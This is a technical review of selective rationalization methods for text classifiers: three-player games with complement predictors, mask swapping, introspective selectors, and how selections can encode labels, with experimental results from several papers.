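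When the selection has room for all three clues, showing them all gives the highest possible accuracy and incurs no penalty, so no selection can do better. The code still incurs a penalty of 0.3. If the margin h is 0.288 or less, showing two matching clues also incurs no penalty, and including the third no longer increases the reward, even when it points the other way.

In general, suppose a code reaches the accuracy A_full of a classifier that reads the whole text, and leaves all the evidence in the complement. A selection of real evidence with accuracy A and gap penalty g beats it when

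λ_gap · (h − g) > A_full − A

If the budget can hold nearly all the evidence, g is close to zero and A is close to A_full, so any reasonable weight is enough. Complement control then rules out a selector that relies on a code throughout. If the budget can hold only a small part of the evidence and the rest repeats it, g is close to h and the left side is close to zero. The comment with "moron" and "jerk" is the limiting case. With a one-word budget, selecting either "moron" or a well-chosen comma gives perfect accuracy, leaves a complement that also gives perfect accuracy, and incurs the penalty h, so the objective scores the two choices equally.

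AskUbuntu, whose questions contain many informative words, may be close to this situation. Mean average precision measures how well a system ranks relevant questions. With 20% of the words selected, the three-player model of Yu and colleagues scored 48.58 on this measure from the rationale and 46.13 from the complement. With a selector that also receives a predicted label, the scores were 48.55 and 48.37, which nearly closed the gap, though early stopping may account for some of the narrowing.

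### An uninformative complement can still omit a deciding word

Showing a majority-matching clue is subtler than using a punctuation code. The clue is real, but a positive clue alone justifies only 80% confidence. The predictor can be 89.6% confident because it has learned how the selector chooses. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a definition that covers both cases. A selection encodes the label if, given the values of the selected words, the fact that the selector chose them still carries information about the label. The sampling effect that Liu and colleagues describe is one way this can happen.

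Puli and colleagues also construct a case in which the complement carries no information about the label and the selection still encodes. The input has three parts, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label copies a if c is 1 and b if c is 0, with a 10% chance of error in both cases. The selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never shows c.

This selection meets all three conditions. The position identifies which part the predictor received, so the predictor is right 90% of the time, which is as good as the full input allows, and sufficiency holds. The complement consists of c and the part that played no role, which together carry no information about the label. H(Y|Rᶜ) is therefore 1 bit, against 0.47 for the rationale, the largest margin any selection could reach. Selecting one part is also as compact as possible. The selection is therefore a global optimum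 of the three-player game, even when the required margin is set to this maximum.

Yet it leaves out c, which determined the choice of a. A reader who sees only that a is 1, and does not know why the selector showed it, can be only 70% sure that the label is 1. Showing c as well would be equally optimal under the hinge version of the game if it fitted the budget, but a penalty on every selected word would favour leaving it out. Jethani and colleagues proved this for two-player training when the input follows a decision tree. The preferred solution omits the features that only determine which branch applies. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If its value is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to a patient's risk of death; if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. A selector can show the right image each time and never show the troponin value. *Hide&Seek* (2026)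 finds that two jointly trained methods, L2X and INVASE, can still leak information through the mask in a more relaxed setting, where the label may depend only on whether a feature is positive or negative.

A complement predictor would not expose the omission, because c is useless without the part that the selector took away. Similarly, Puli and colleagues proved that two existing evaluation methods that retrain a classifier on the unselected input give this selection their best possible score. In an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, where a colour patch determined which picture counted, one of these methods gave a score of 0.69 both to a selection that hid the colour and to one that showed it.

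The same pattern appeared in text. Puli and colleagues wrote short reviews with one adjective describing the writer's day and another describing a film, followed by a sentence that either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. They asked the language model Llama 3 to predict the sentiment about the film and to select every word its selection relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective did so. Llama 3 was not trained in a selection game, so this does not measure what a three-player model would do, but it shows how natural such a rationale looks.

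### Evidence in the data and evidence the predictor uses

All three conditions refer to the label Y, the rationale R and the complement Rᶜ. They constrain where information about the label lies but not how the predictor reaches its prediction, so a rationale can contain all of that information while the predictor relies on something trivial.

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) make this objection to the three-player game. They start from a selector that classifies the full text itself, then shows the first word if its answer is positive and the first two words if it is negative. Complement control would penalize this, but the selector can avoid the penalty by adding a comprehensive rationale to the cue, and the predictor can still use only the cue. If the budget has room for the extra words, this selection has the same loss as one without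 the cue, so the theorem does not distinguish between them. Zheng and colleagues point out that the cue is also harder to spot in this case, because the added evidence makes the rationale look reasonable.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the rationale is for. Puli and colleagues distinguish explanations of the data, which should identify the inputs that predict the label in the population, from explanations of a model, which should identify the inputs that predict the model's output. Comprehensiveness, as Yu and colleagues define it, belongs to the first kind. If a moderator wants every insult in a comment highlighted, a predictor that ignores most of them does little harm. But the same highlighting would not show an auditor which insults led the system to remove the comment.

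Even when the goal is to explain the data, the condition does not distinguish reasons for the label from mere correlates. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, give the example of a beer's taste, which helps predict its appearance rating because good brands tend to do well on both. Remarks about taste therefore count as left-out evidence about appearance, and a large enough margin pushes the selector to include them.

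## Stopping the complement predictor from reading the blanks

The number and position of the blanks that the selected words leave in the complement can reveal the label, even when the remaining words do not. Carton and colleagues dealt with this problem in the extractive adversarial network, a three-player game that predates the one by Yu and colleagues. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* mentions the earlier design only in its second version.

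Carton and colleagues wanted a model that highlights every personal attack in a comment and little or nothing in a harmless one. They were not trying to prevent codes, which were probably a smaller risk for their model because it predicts a score instead of a class. Yu and colleagues argue that predicting a score gives the selector finer feedback, which makes a code less likely to form.

### The selector's objective

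The training data are roughly 100,000 Wikipedia comments that crowd workers rated. The label y runs from 0 (no attack) to 1. Write f for the predictor, f_c for the complement predictor, and ∅ for a text in which every word is blank. The selector minimizes:

cost = [f(R) − y]² + λ₁ · Σ zᵢ + λ₁λ₂ · Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁| + λ₃ · [f_c(Rᶜ) − f_c(∅)]²

The first three terms are the two-player objective of Lei and colleagues, with the weight on switches written as λ₁λ₂. The new last term penalizes any difference between the complement predictor's output on the complement and its output on a blank text. If an attack remains in the complement, f_c(Rᶜ) rises above f_c(∅) and the selector is penalized.

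Carton and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.0015, λ₂ to 2 and λ₃ to 1, which makes this penalty large compared with the penalty for selecting a word. Suppose the selector has picked "moron" and left "jerk", and the complement predictor outputs 0.80 for the complement and 0.05 for a blank text. Leaving "jerk" then adds (0.80 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.56 to the loss, while selecting it as a separate piece adds at most 0.0015 + 2 · 0.003 = 0.0075. Selecting a word lowers the loss even if leaving it would raise the complement predictor's output only from 0.05 to 0.14.

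Unlike the margin loss, this term does not contain the label, which matters when a complement is misleading. If the words left over from a harmless comment push the complement predictor's output to 0.80, the squared error is high, which helps the selector reach the margin. Under the objective of Carton and colleagues, the same complement receives a penalty of 0.56, because the term penalizes any departure from the blank-text output, right or wrong. The term also applies to each comment separately, so the selector cannot trade one comment off against another, as it can with a margin on average losses.

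### Choosing what an empty rationale means

The model's default, its output for a blank text, is the sigmoid σ(b) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ), which depends only on b, the bias of the predictor's final layer. A randomly initialized bias gives a default of about 0.5. Carton and colleagues set b to ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, which gives a default of 0.05, so an empty rationale means "probably no attack".

For a harmless comment, an empty rationale has a squared error of 0.25 when the default is 0.5. In the two-player model, where λ₁ is 0.0006, selecting one isolated word adds a penalty of at most 0.003. The selector can therefore lower its total loss by highlighting a harmless word that the predictor associates with harmless comments. With a default of 0.05, the error of an empty rationale is only 0.0025, and highlighting such a word no longer lowers the loss.

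Initializing or fixing the predictor's bias at −2.94 lowered the model's own loss even late in training, although the predictor could in principle learn a suitable bias by itself. This remedy suits tasks where a lack of evidence points to one label. Carton and colleagues note that beer reviews have no such default label.

### How blanks reveal the label

Leaving harmless comments unhighlighted creates a new problem. If the selector works correctly, only attacking comments have blanks. A complement predictor trained on these complements can output a high score whenever it finds a blank, without using the remaining words.

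Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse the same leak in images. They study tests that remove the pixels an explanation marks as important and then retrain a classifier on the rest. Their analysis uses mutual information, I(A;B), the number of bits by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. With Z for the mask, it gives

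I(Y;Rᶜ) = I(Y;Rᶜ|Z) + I(Y;Z) − I(Y;Z|Rᶜ)

The left side is all the information the complement gives about the label. On the right, I(Y;Rᶜ|Z) is what the remaining content adds once the mask is known, and I(Y;Z) is what the mask gives by itself. The subtracted term is what the mask would add once the complement is known. When blanks are visible, the complement shows the whole mask, so the subtracted term is zero and the left side includes all of I(Y;Z).

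Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A sensible explanation marks the object, but removing the object leaves a hole on the same side, which reveals the answer.

Because visible blanks reveal the mask Z, H(Y|Rᶜ) cannot exceed H(Y|Z). If every comment is either an attack or harmless, and the selector highlights all attacks and nothing else, the mask determines the label. H(Y|Rᶜ) is then 0, and comprehensiveness fails for every positive margin even though the complement contains no attack.

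The selector cannot lower the resulting penalty by selecting more evidence, because there is none left. It could lower the penalty by also selecting a word or two in harmless comments, which would make blanks a less reliable sign of an attack. Each isolated word selected this way adds at most 0.0075 to the loss, while the penalty on an attacking comment can reach (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.90. The leak would thus push the selector towards highlighting words in harmless comments, the opposite of what Carton and colleagues wanted.

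### Swapping masks within a batch

To solve this, they train the complement predictor partly on the wrong masks. They sort each training batch by label, then randomly choose, with equal probability, whether each comment keeps its own mask or receives the mask of the comment at the mirrored position. The highest-scoring comment is thus paired with the lowest-scoring one. Every comment keeps its own label.

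Carton and colleagues illustrate this with an invented batch of five comments. Suppose the selector picks "moron" and "jerk" from the first comment, "real piece of work" from the second, and nothing from the others. If the second and fifth comments receive new masks, the complement predictor trains on the following texts:

| Label | Mask | Text with blanks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own | · , please leave me alone . · |
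| 1 | From the fourth comment | you are a real piece of work |
| 0 | Own | why did you revert my edits ? |
| 0 | Own | this article is a good piece of work |
| 0 | From the first comment | · ' t jerk me around , · |

Before the swap, both attacks had blanks and no harmless comment did. Now one attack and one harmless comment have them, so a blank is no longer a reliable sign of an attack.

The swap also has a benefit that Carton and colleagues do not mention. As the selector improves, attacks disappear from the complements, so a complement predictor trained only on complements would have few chances to learn what an attack looks like. With the swap, it trains on "you are a real piece of work" in full, with the correct label. They do mention that the swap slows learning, because the complement predictor trains on some texts unlike those it will later score.

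Swapping masks affects only how the complement predictor learns. The selector's penalty still depends on that predictor's output for each comment's real complement, which comes from the comment's own mask.

The correlation disappears completely only when the batch is balanced, so part of the leak remains unless training rebalances the batches. Take a batch of 100 comments with 10 attacks, and a selector that highlights only the attacks. After swapping, an average of 5 attacks and 5 harmless comments have blanks, while 5 attacks and 85 harmless comments have none. So 50% of the comments with blanks are attacks, compared with about 6% of those without. This imbalance is realistic, since about 90% of the comments in the Wikipedia collection score below 0.5 for toxicity, according to *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick,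 2020).

Masks independent of the text would remove the correlation at any balance. Jethani and colleagues train their evaluation predictor on such masks, keeping each input feature with a probability of one half. But these masks would blank about half of each comment, whereas a real complement usually lacks only a few words. Swapped masks have the sizes and shapes that the selector produces.

*Hide&Seek* instead hides the mask by filling the gaps with values drawn at random from the data. The predictor would have to learn which combinations of values are unusual before it could find the gaps. The method worked on tables, images and gene data, but it may work less well on text, since a random word in a sentence can be as conspicuous as a blank and might itself be an insult.

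### What swapping gives up

The toy cases suggest that the complement predictor should sometimes be able to use the blanks, a possibility that neither Carton and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues discuss. In the first-word, last-word code, the position of the gap reveals the label. But after swapping, gap positions no longer predict the label in training, so the complement predictor learns to ignore them.

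This loss hardly matters for a plain code, because the real evidence is still in the complement. It matters for the selector that Zheng and colleagues describe, which puts all the evidence into the rationale and adds a positional cue for the predictor. The gaps are then the only trace of the cue in the complement. A complement predictor that uses the gaps penalizes the cue, but training it on swapped masks removes that penalty.

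But a complement predictor that uses the gaps also penalizes legitimate selections whose size or position depends on the label, such as the object on the left of the picture. Swapping removes both penalties together.

The better choice therefore depends on the task. Masks for comments containing attacks necessarily differ from masks for harmless comments, so visible blanks would do more harm than good. In film reviews, both labels have evidence to select, and Jacovi and Goldberg found that the masks of a separately trained selector revealed little about the decision. Leaving the blanks visible there would penalize an honest selector only a little, and would still penalize a cue. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, whose main experiments are on beer reviews, describes no step to hide them.

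### Results on annotated comments

To test the rationales, Carton and colleagues had 40 students mark the personal attacks in 1,089 comments. About four students marked each comment, and a word counts as marked if a majority of them marked it. The test set has 540 of these comments. In the table, precision is the share of selected words that the students marked, recall is the share of marked words that the model selected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Phrase recall counts a marked phrase as found if the model selected any word in it.

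| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Phrase recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player model | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| With default output of 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| With default output and complement predictor | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Average student | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The default output improved precision, as expected if it stopped the selector from highlighting harmless words. Adding the complement predictor then raised recall by 0.09 without lowering precision, and F1 came close to the average student's, which Carton and colleagues measured against the majority vote of the other students. Classification accuracy was 95% for all three models.

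Recall rose despite a heavier length penalty. Carton and colleagues tuned λ₁ for F1 on separate annotated comments, and the best value was 0.0006 without the complement predictor and 0.0015 with it. Human annotations influenced the settings, although the networks did not train on them.

Adding the complement predictor barely changed phrase recall, which rose from 0.86 to 0.87. Most of the newly selected words must therefore lie in phrases that the model had already partly highlighted. The complement predictor made the highlights more complete but found few additional attacks.

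One reason is that the two-player model was already selecting more than it needed. Of the comments with at least one attack, 29% had several. To find out why the length penalty had not cut these rationales down to a single attack, Carton and colleagues removed one piece at a time from rationales with several pieces and recalculated the objective. For the two-player model with the default output, removal improved the objective 65% of the time, but the other 35% of removals worsened it so much that removing a piece made the objective worse on average. They conclude that the selector includes extra phrases as a hedge because it cannot reliably identify which ones the predictor needs.

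With the complement predictor, the share of unnecessary phrases fell to 47%. This figure is hard to interpret because the objective also changed. The heavier length penalty increases the gain from removing a phrase, while the complement term, if the test included it, reduces that gain. Carton and colleagues call the improvement in recall modest and expect a larger one where the two-player model actually produces minimal rationales.

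Complete rationales made almost no difference to people's accuracy in the 2020 study by Carton and colleagues. Participants estimated how many other people would find a comment toxic, choosing among four ranges. Those who saw the model's prediction were right 52.5% of the time without highlights, 52.4% with the full rationale, and 52.6% with only its most predictive piece. This was a weak test of completeness because the model predicted that about half of the comments were non-toxic and highlighted little or nothing in them.

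Highlights did change which mistakes people made. Among participants who received no prediction, the full rationale raised the false negative rate from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered the false positive rate from 17.9% to 13.3%. Carton and colleagues suspect that people concentrate on the highlighted text and neglect the rest. If so, a moderator is more likely to miss an attack that the selector leaves out.

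## Telling the selector the label first

A complement predictor changes the selector's penalties but doesn't make its search easier. The selector must still determine both which label fits the text and which words support that label.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of an online review of a book holder, for which the correct label is positive. The reviewer finds the product nice and sturdy but "a little too expensive". If the selector can choose only one phrase, choosing the complaint about the price will mislead the predictor. A selector that hasn't assessed the whole review has no basis for preferring the praise.

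*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives this as one reason why accuracy is lower in the two-player game. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the model of Lei and colleagues had a higher error rate than similar networks trained on full texts on all nine datasets, by between 7% and 160%. Some of this difference may come from the length budget.

### A classifier in front of the selector

Yu and colleagues propose an introspective selector, which predicts the label before it looks for evidence. A classifier pretrained on full texts makes the prediction:

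ỹ(X) = argmax_y p̃(Y = y | X)

Here p̃ is the classifier's estimate of each label's probability, and argmax picks the label with the highest estimate. A second network, the tagger, then reads the text together with this label and outputs the mask:

z(X) = z̃(X, ỹ(X))

The tagger is an LSTM, which passes a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from word to word. This list usually starts as all zeros, but Yu and colleagues start it with an embedding of the predicted label, a list of numbers learned for that label. The tagger can therefore give the same review different masks depending on whether the predicted label is "positive" or "negative".

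The classifier and the tagger together form the selector, and the rest of the three-player game is unchanged. Argmax passes on only the winning label, so no gradient flows back through it and the selector's reward cannot alter the classifier's predictions.

For the book holder, a tagger that starts from "positive" only has to find praise. In the earlier example with three clues, choosing a clue that matches the majority raised accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. An introspective selector also receives something close to the majority verdict before it chooses.

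### A shorter path to a code

Giving the selector the label also makes degeneration easier. An ordinary selector must learn to classify texts before it can encode the label, but an introspective selector receives the label as an input. If there are two labels, it can encode them with a single token, such as a comma for one and a full stop for the other. This rule depends only on the label and the current token, so the selector can learn it without learning anything about sentiment. A predictor that learns the same rule will be as accurate as the classifier.

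The selector can do the same with more labels. Yu and colleagues also test their models on a task with 19 classes, where the label is the relation between two marked words. In a sentence of at least 19 words, the position of one selected word is enough to identify any of the 19 classes.

Introspection may also make it easier for a code to form. Liu and colleagues trace such codes to chance differences in selection. With introspection, the tagger starts from a different hidden state for each of the two labels, so its choices will probably differ between labels even before training.

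Yu and colleagues print three rationales for the beer review that mentions swamp water:

| Model | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Two-player | "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no", "no" |
| Two-player, introspective | ". looks", "no", "no" |
| Three-player, introspective | "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross", "no lacing" |

The introspective two-player model dropped "really cloudy", the clearest evidence in the first rationale. Each "no" it selected comes from a real complaint ("no head, no lacing"), but a reader can't tell from the rationale what the beer lacked. This is one review, chosen as an illustration, but introspection without a third player also made the rationales worse in the test results, even though it raised accuracy.

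Codes based on punctuation may also occur without introspection. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to recover a model's decisions from simple counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and words. When they tested the model of Lei and colleagues on film reviews, counts from the rationale recovered 57.8% of decisions, and counts from the full text recovered 51.2%. The signal is weak, and some of it may reflect rationale length instead of punctuation.

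A code earns the same reward with or without introspection, because the reward depends only on the masks and the predictions made from them. Introspection just makes the code easier to find during training. Yu and colleagues therefore describe the third player as critical for the introspective model.

### Why the theorem still applies

The theorem about the three-player optimum requires a selector that computes the rationale from the text alone. The introspective selector meets this requirement because the predicted label it gives the tagger, ỹ(X), is itself a function of the text. The resulting mask depends only on X, so the introspective selector is a special case of the ordinary one.

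The true label would not meet the requirement. *Don't be fooled* gives the example of a hospital discharge note that contains the words "denies chest pain". Suppose the full note implies a 55% chance of readmission. If the patient was readmitted, a method given this label can leave out "denies", which may raise the apparent chance to 80%. The paper proves that a method using only the predicted label cannot leak the true label in this way on average.

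However, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the introspective selector. The tagger can ignore the label, so with enough capacity it can produce any mask an ordinary selector can, and the best attainable loss is the same. Any advantage must come from easier training or from limits on the networks' capacity.

The theorem also concerns the true distribution of texts and labels, not the training sample. An overfitted classifier may predict nearly every training label correctly, including labels that the text does not determine. On the training texts, ỹ then nearly always matches the true label, and a code that transmits it will perform better in training than on new texts.

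### Deciding first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg raise a more basic objection. A selector that has already chosen a label can pick whatever text will make the predictor output that label. They call this a dominant selector. The rationale then supports the decision without showing how the model made it, yet people who see a rationale tend to assume that the selector picked out the important passages and the predictor then chose a label based on them.

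They imagine two models that both classify the book-holder review as positive. One shows the predictor only the word "nice", and the other shows it a summary of the review. The summary gives the predictor evidence to weigh, while "nice" leaves it almost nothing to decide. A user also cannot tell from "nice" whether the product's sturdiness affected the result, since the selector may have relied on sturdiness without showing it.

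In a second, more troubling invented example, a film review calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting and adds that the writer was "only disappointed that it's so short". The model wrongly classifies the review as negative because "Iran" is strongly correlated with negative reviews in its training data, but the selector shows the predictor "disappointed". By itself this word is weaker evidence than "Iran", since people also write "not disappointed". It becomes as reliable as "Iran" because the selector shows it only after choosing the label "negative". A user would conclude that "disappointed" caused the error, when the cause was "Iran".

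"Disappointed" is a meaningful word that a person might well have highlighted, so selecting it is different from signaling the label with punctuation. The selector in the example learned from rationales marked by people, who avoid citing "Iran" as a reason. The selectors in the three-player game have no such training, but a tight length budget can also make them leave out part of what they relied on.

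Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a hidden first prediction can arise in any selection game where the selector trains on the task's labels. The introspective selector makes this first prediction by design. Zheng and colleagues construct an example to show that removing the explicit classifier would not remove the problem. In their example, a classifier reads the full text, and a fixed rule then selects the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the classifier's answer. A single network trained to imitate these choices would look like an ordinary selector with sensible rationales. An explicit classifier at least lets the user see the first prediction.

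The two papers disagree about the remedy. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish a summary, which is selected before the decision, from evidence, which is selected afterward to support it. They consider both legitimate as long as users know which one they are getting. Their proposal provides evidence. One model predicts the label from the full text, and this prediction is final. The selector then looks for a part of the text from which the same model makes the same prediction. The selected text cannot influence the decision, but it may leave out some of what the model relied on.

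Zheng and colleagues want the selection to come before the decision, with the selector acting as an "unbiased evidence collector" that gathers what is relevant to every class and leaves the decision to the predictor. The introspective selector fits neither view, because it selects after a decision, but the final label comes from a second network that reads only the selection.

### How far complement control helps

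The best defense of the introspective selector is that complement control forces the real evidence into the rationale. Suppose the selector shows "disappointed" and leaves "Iran" in the complement. If "Iran" predicts negative reviews in the data, the complement predictor will learn to use it, and the selector will incur a penalty until it moves "Iran" into the rationale, where the user can see it. Similarly, a selector that shows only "nice" leaves the sturdiness in the complement, where it helps predict the label, so it is penalized too. The selector may still choose the label first, but it can no longer support that choice with one convenient word while leaving most of the evidence out of the rationale.

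This works only as far as the length budget and the margin allow, and it has a further limit specific to introspection. The complement predictor trains on the correct label Y, not on the classifier's prediction ỹ, so complement control targets words that predict the label in the data, which may not be the words that influenced the classifier. If the classifier reacts to "Iran" only because of a quirk in its own training, and the word does not otherwise predict the label, the selector is not penalized for leaving it in the complement. Training the complement predictor on ỹ would bring the penalty closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg ask for, although it would still detect only correlation with the classifier's output.

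Even a rationale that contains all the relevant words would not show how the classifier weighed them or rule out the hidden cue that Zheng and colleagues describe. Puli and colleagues show that if a selection does not encode the label, it must contain all the informative inputs that went into choosing it. The introspective mask depends on ỹ, which may depend on any word in the text. Complement control pushes the rationale towards meeting that requirement but does not guarantee that it will.

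Experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that people cannot easily work out a selector's behaviour from its rationales. The researchers replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms and kept the cases where the model's prediction stayed the same. The rationale still changed in about 23% of cases for one two-player model and 34% for another. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, which is close to what guessing would give. The study was small, and neither model had a third player or an introspective selector. But complement control does not make the selector's choices easier to follow, so there is little reason to expect a better result with it.

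Brinner and Zarrieß similarly write that the three-player game solves the dominant-selector problem only "in part". In their model, the classifier trains on unaltered text, so the rationale cannot determine its prediction.

### When the first label is wrong

The clearest drawback of choosing the label first is that the classifier can be wrong. On the beer reviews that Yu and colleagues cut down to the text about appearance, a full-text classifier was 87.1% accurate, so about one review in eight would start with the wrong label. The selector then looks for words that support this label, and most reviews contain some. The predictor receives one-sided evidence and will probably repeat the mistake, now with a rationale that makes the mistake look justified.

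Complement control discourages this during training. If the selector gathers evidence for the wrong label, the evidence for the correct one stays in the complement. The predictor is then likely to be wrong and the complement predictor right, which is the worst of the four outcomes in the earlier reward table (−1.25). The tagger also reads the text, so it could in principle learn to override a wrong label, but only from training texts that the classifier gets wrong. An overfitted classifier makes few mistakes on its training texts, so the tagger may learn to follow the label almost always, and there is no reward to correct it on new texts.

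A correct label can also produce a one-sided rationale. The tagger receives only the winning label, so its input is the same whether that label's estimated probability is 52% or 99%. *Don't be fooled* proves that explanations based on the predicted label can make that label appear more likely than the full input does. In the example with three clues, two positive clues and one negative clue together make a positive label 80% likely. If the selector shows only the two positive clues, a reader who doesn't know how it chose them will estimate 94%. As calculated earlier, this selection has no gap penalty if the margin is 0.288 or less.

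The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital case in which a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 52%, and a clinician starting a shift has time to read only the highlighted parts of the notes. If the highlights support the predicted outcome, the clinician will miss contrary findings that might change the patient's care.

Wrong labels also make errors harder to diagnose. Jacovi and Goldberg note that developers use rationales to tell whether a model used the wrong part of a text or misinterpreted the right part. With an introspective selector, a poor selection may result only from the classifier's earlier mistake. Recording ỹ next to the final prediction helps locate the fault. If ỹ was correct and the final prediction was not, the error arose in the tagger or the predictor. If both were wrong in the same way, the error probably began in the classifier.

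## What complement control changed in experiments

Yu and colleagues compared the two-player and three-player games, each with an ordinary and an introspective selector. If introspection makes codes easier to find, the third player should matter most for the introspective selector. The results fit this prediction, but much of the evidence stayed in the complement.

### Agreement with human annotations

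The first task uses whole beer reviews, which discuss several aspects of a beer. The label is whether the appearance rating is above or below 0.6. The models trained on 80,000 reviews, and annotators marked the sentences about appearance in another 994 reviews. These sentences contain about 18% of the words, so a rationale limited to 10% of the words cannot cover them all. Yu and colleagues therefore measured precision with 10% rationales and recall with 20% rationales.

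| Model | Accuracy at 10% | Precision at 10% | Accuracy at 20% | Recall at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 65.70 | 17.75 | 72.31 | 19.84 |
| Two-player | 82.05 | 86.14 | 83.88 | 79.98 |
| Three-player | 83.45 | 86.54 | 84.25 | 85.16 |
| Two-player, introspective | 87.10 | 68.37 | 87.50 | 59.63 |
| Three-player, introspective | 86.16 | 85.67 | 86.86 | 79.40 |

A classifier given the full text was 87.59% accurate. The introspective two-player model almost matched it using a tenth of the words, although nearly a third of those words came from sentences that weren't about appearance. High accuracy with poor selections is what we would expect if the selected words served as a code for the label. Adding the third player lowered accuracy by about one point but raised precision by 17 points and recall by 20.

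The ordinary selector gained much less. Its precision rose by 0.4 points, which means little without repeated runs, but its recall at 20% rose by 5 points. The length budget may explain the difference. A 10% budget forces some of the marked text to stay in the complement, while a 20% budget has just enough room to select all of it.

The three-player model without introspection had the highest recall. Adding the third player to the model with introspection only brought recall back to about the level of the ordinary two-player model, though accuracy was 3 points higher.

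Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this task is easy. Most reviews describe appearance in a single sentence. A selector can find that sentence by topic alone, and every word in it counts as correct.

### Evidence left in the complement

The other two tasks have no marked rationales, so the main measure is how accurately a predictor can infer the label from the complement. One task uses only the passages about appearance, with 12,000 training reviews and rationales that average eight words in four pieces. The other is the 19-class relation task, with 7,000 training sentences and rationales of six words in three pieces.

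| Model | Beer, rationale | Beer, complement | Relations, rationale | Relations, complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text selected | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Two-player | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| Three-player | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Two-player, introspective | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| Three-player, introspective | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

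When the rationale is the full text, the complement is empty and the complement predictor can only guess. Its accuracy in this case, 51.3% on beer and 4.9% on relations, is therefore the lowest to expect on each task.

On the beer reviews, the introspective two-player model removed less evidence than random selection did. Its complements gave 85.8% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for the complements of randomly chosen words. Its own predictor was still 87.0% accurate with the words it selected, which is the paper's clearest sign of a code. Adding the third player lowered complement accuracy to 73.6% on the beer reviews, and from 56.6% to 29.1% on relations.

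For the ordinary selector, the drop on relations was smaller, from 36.8% to 30.9%. On beer it was 1.4 points, which sampling error alone could produce on either of the held-out sets (1,362 and 1,695 reviews).

Even in the best three-player results, complement accuracy is well above guessing. On beer, it is 73.2%, about 60% of the way from guessing to the accuracy of the full text. On relations, it is 29.1%, about a third of the way. In the beer review that mentions swamp water, for example, the three-player rationale includes "pretty gross" and "no lacing" but leaves "like swamp water" and "no head" in the complement. Two possible reasons are the short length budget and slack in the margin.

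Two sentences from the relation task show how the third player changes a selection. The first is about bird flu, and its label is the cause-effect relation between "viruses" and "infections". The two-player rationale leaves out "infections", while the introspective three-player rationale includes both words. The second is about working for a software company to pay off college loans, and its label is the relation between "software" and "company". The introspective three-player model also selects "working for" and "loans". Yu and colleagues suspect that such words correlate with the label in this dataset. If so, the complement predictor could use them to predict the label, and training would push the selector to include them even though they are irrelevant to the relation.

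On AskUbuntu, the question-matching task, the complement's scores changed little. Mean average precision was 51.55 with the full text and 38.97 with no text. In the two-player game, the complement scored higher (47.84) than the rationale (43.64). Adding the third player reversed this order, mostly by improving the rationale, which rose to 48.58, while the complement fell only to 46.13. With introspection, the complement fell from 49.27 to 48.37.

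### Human readers

Yu and colleagues also showed people complements of the single-aspect beer reviews, with an asterisk in place of each selected word. Two evaluators who were not authors first guessed whether the review was positive or negative, then said whether the text had given them enough clues to tell. They guessed first because people asked only whether a text is unpredictable may say yes to save time.

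| Model | "Cannot tell" | Accuracy, all texts | Accuracy, remaining texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player | 43.5% | 63.5% | 69.0% |
| Three-player, introspective | 54.0% | 58.0% | 66.3% |

The rise in "cannot tell" answers is statistically significant (p < 0.005). The table also implies that when evaluators said they could not tell, they guessed correctly about 56% of the time with the two-player complements and 51% with the three-player ones, which is close to chance.

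The test compares an ordinary two-player model with an introspective three-player one, so it changes two things at once. The third player is the likelier cause of the improvement, since introspection alone made complements easier for a classifier to label. The evaluators agreed on "cannot tell" for 76% of a sample of 50 texts, compared with about 50% if they had answered at random. Yu and colleagues do not report how many texts the evaluators judged in total.

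People were also less accurate than the complement predictor when given complements from the introspective three-player model (58.0% compared with 73.6%). The predictor may have learned weak correlations that people do not notice, or used the positions of the blanks. In either case, a text that looks uninformative to a person can still contain a good deal of information about the label.

### Scoring with the training adversary

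The complement accuracies in the table come from different kinds of predictor. The two-player models have no complement predictor, so Yu and colleagues trained an extra one on the words these models left out, with no effect on the selector. They describe this step only for the two-player models. The three-player scores therefore appear to come from the complement predictor that took part in the game, which the selector was trained to defeat.

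This comparison favours the three-player models, because a low score from their complement predictor may only mean that it has not learned to use the remaining evidence. The extra predictor for the two-player models did not have this disadvantage.

The 12-point drop for introspection on beer is probably real, because the human annotations of whole reviews show a similar improvement and do not depend on any complement predictor. The smaller drops for the ordinary selector are less certain. Much evidence certainly stayed in the complement, since a better predictor could only find more.

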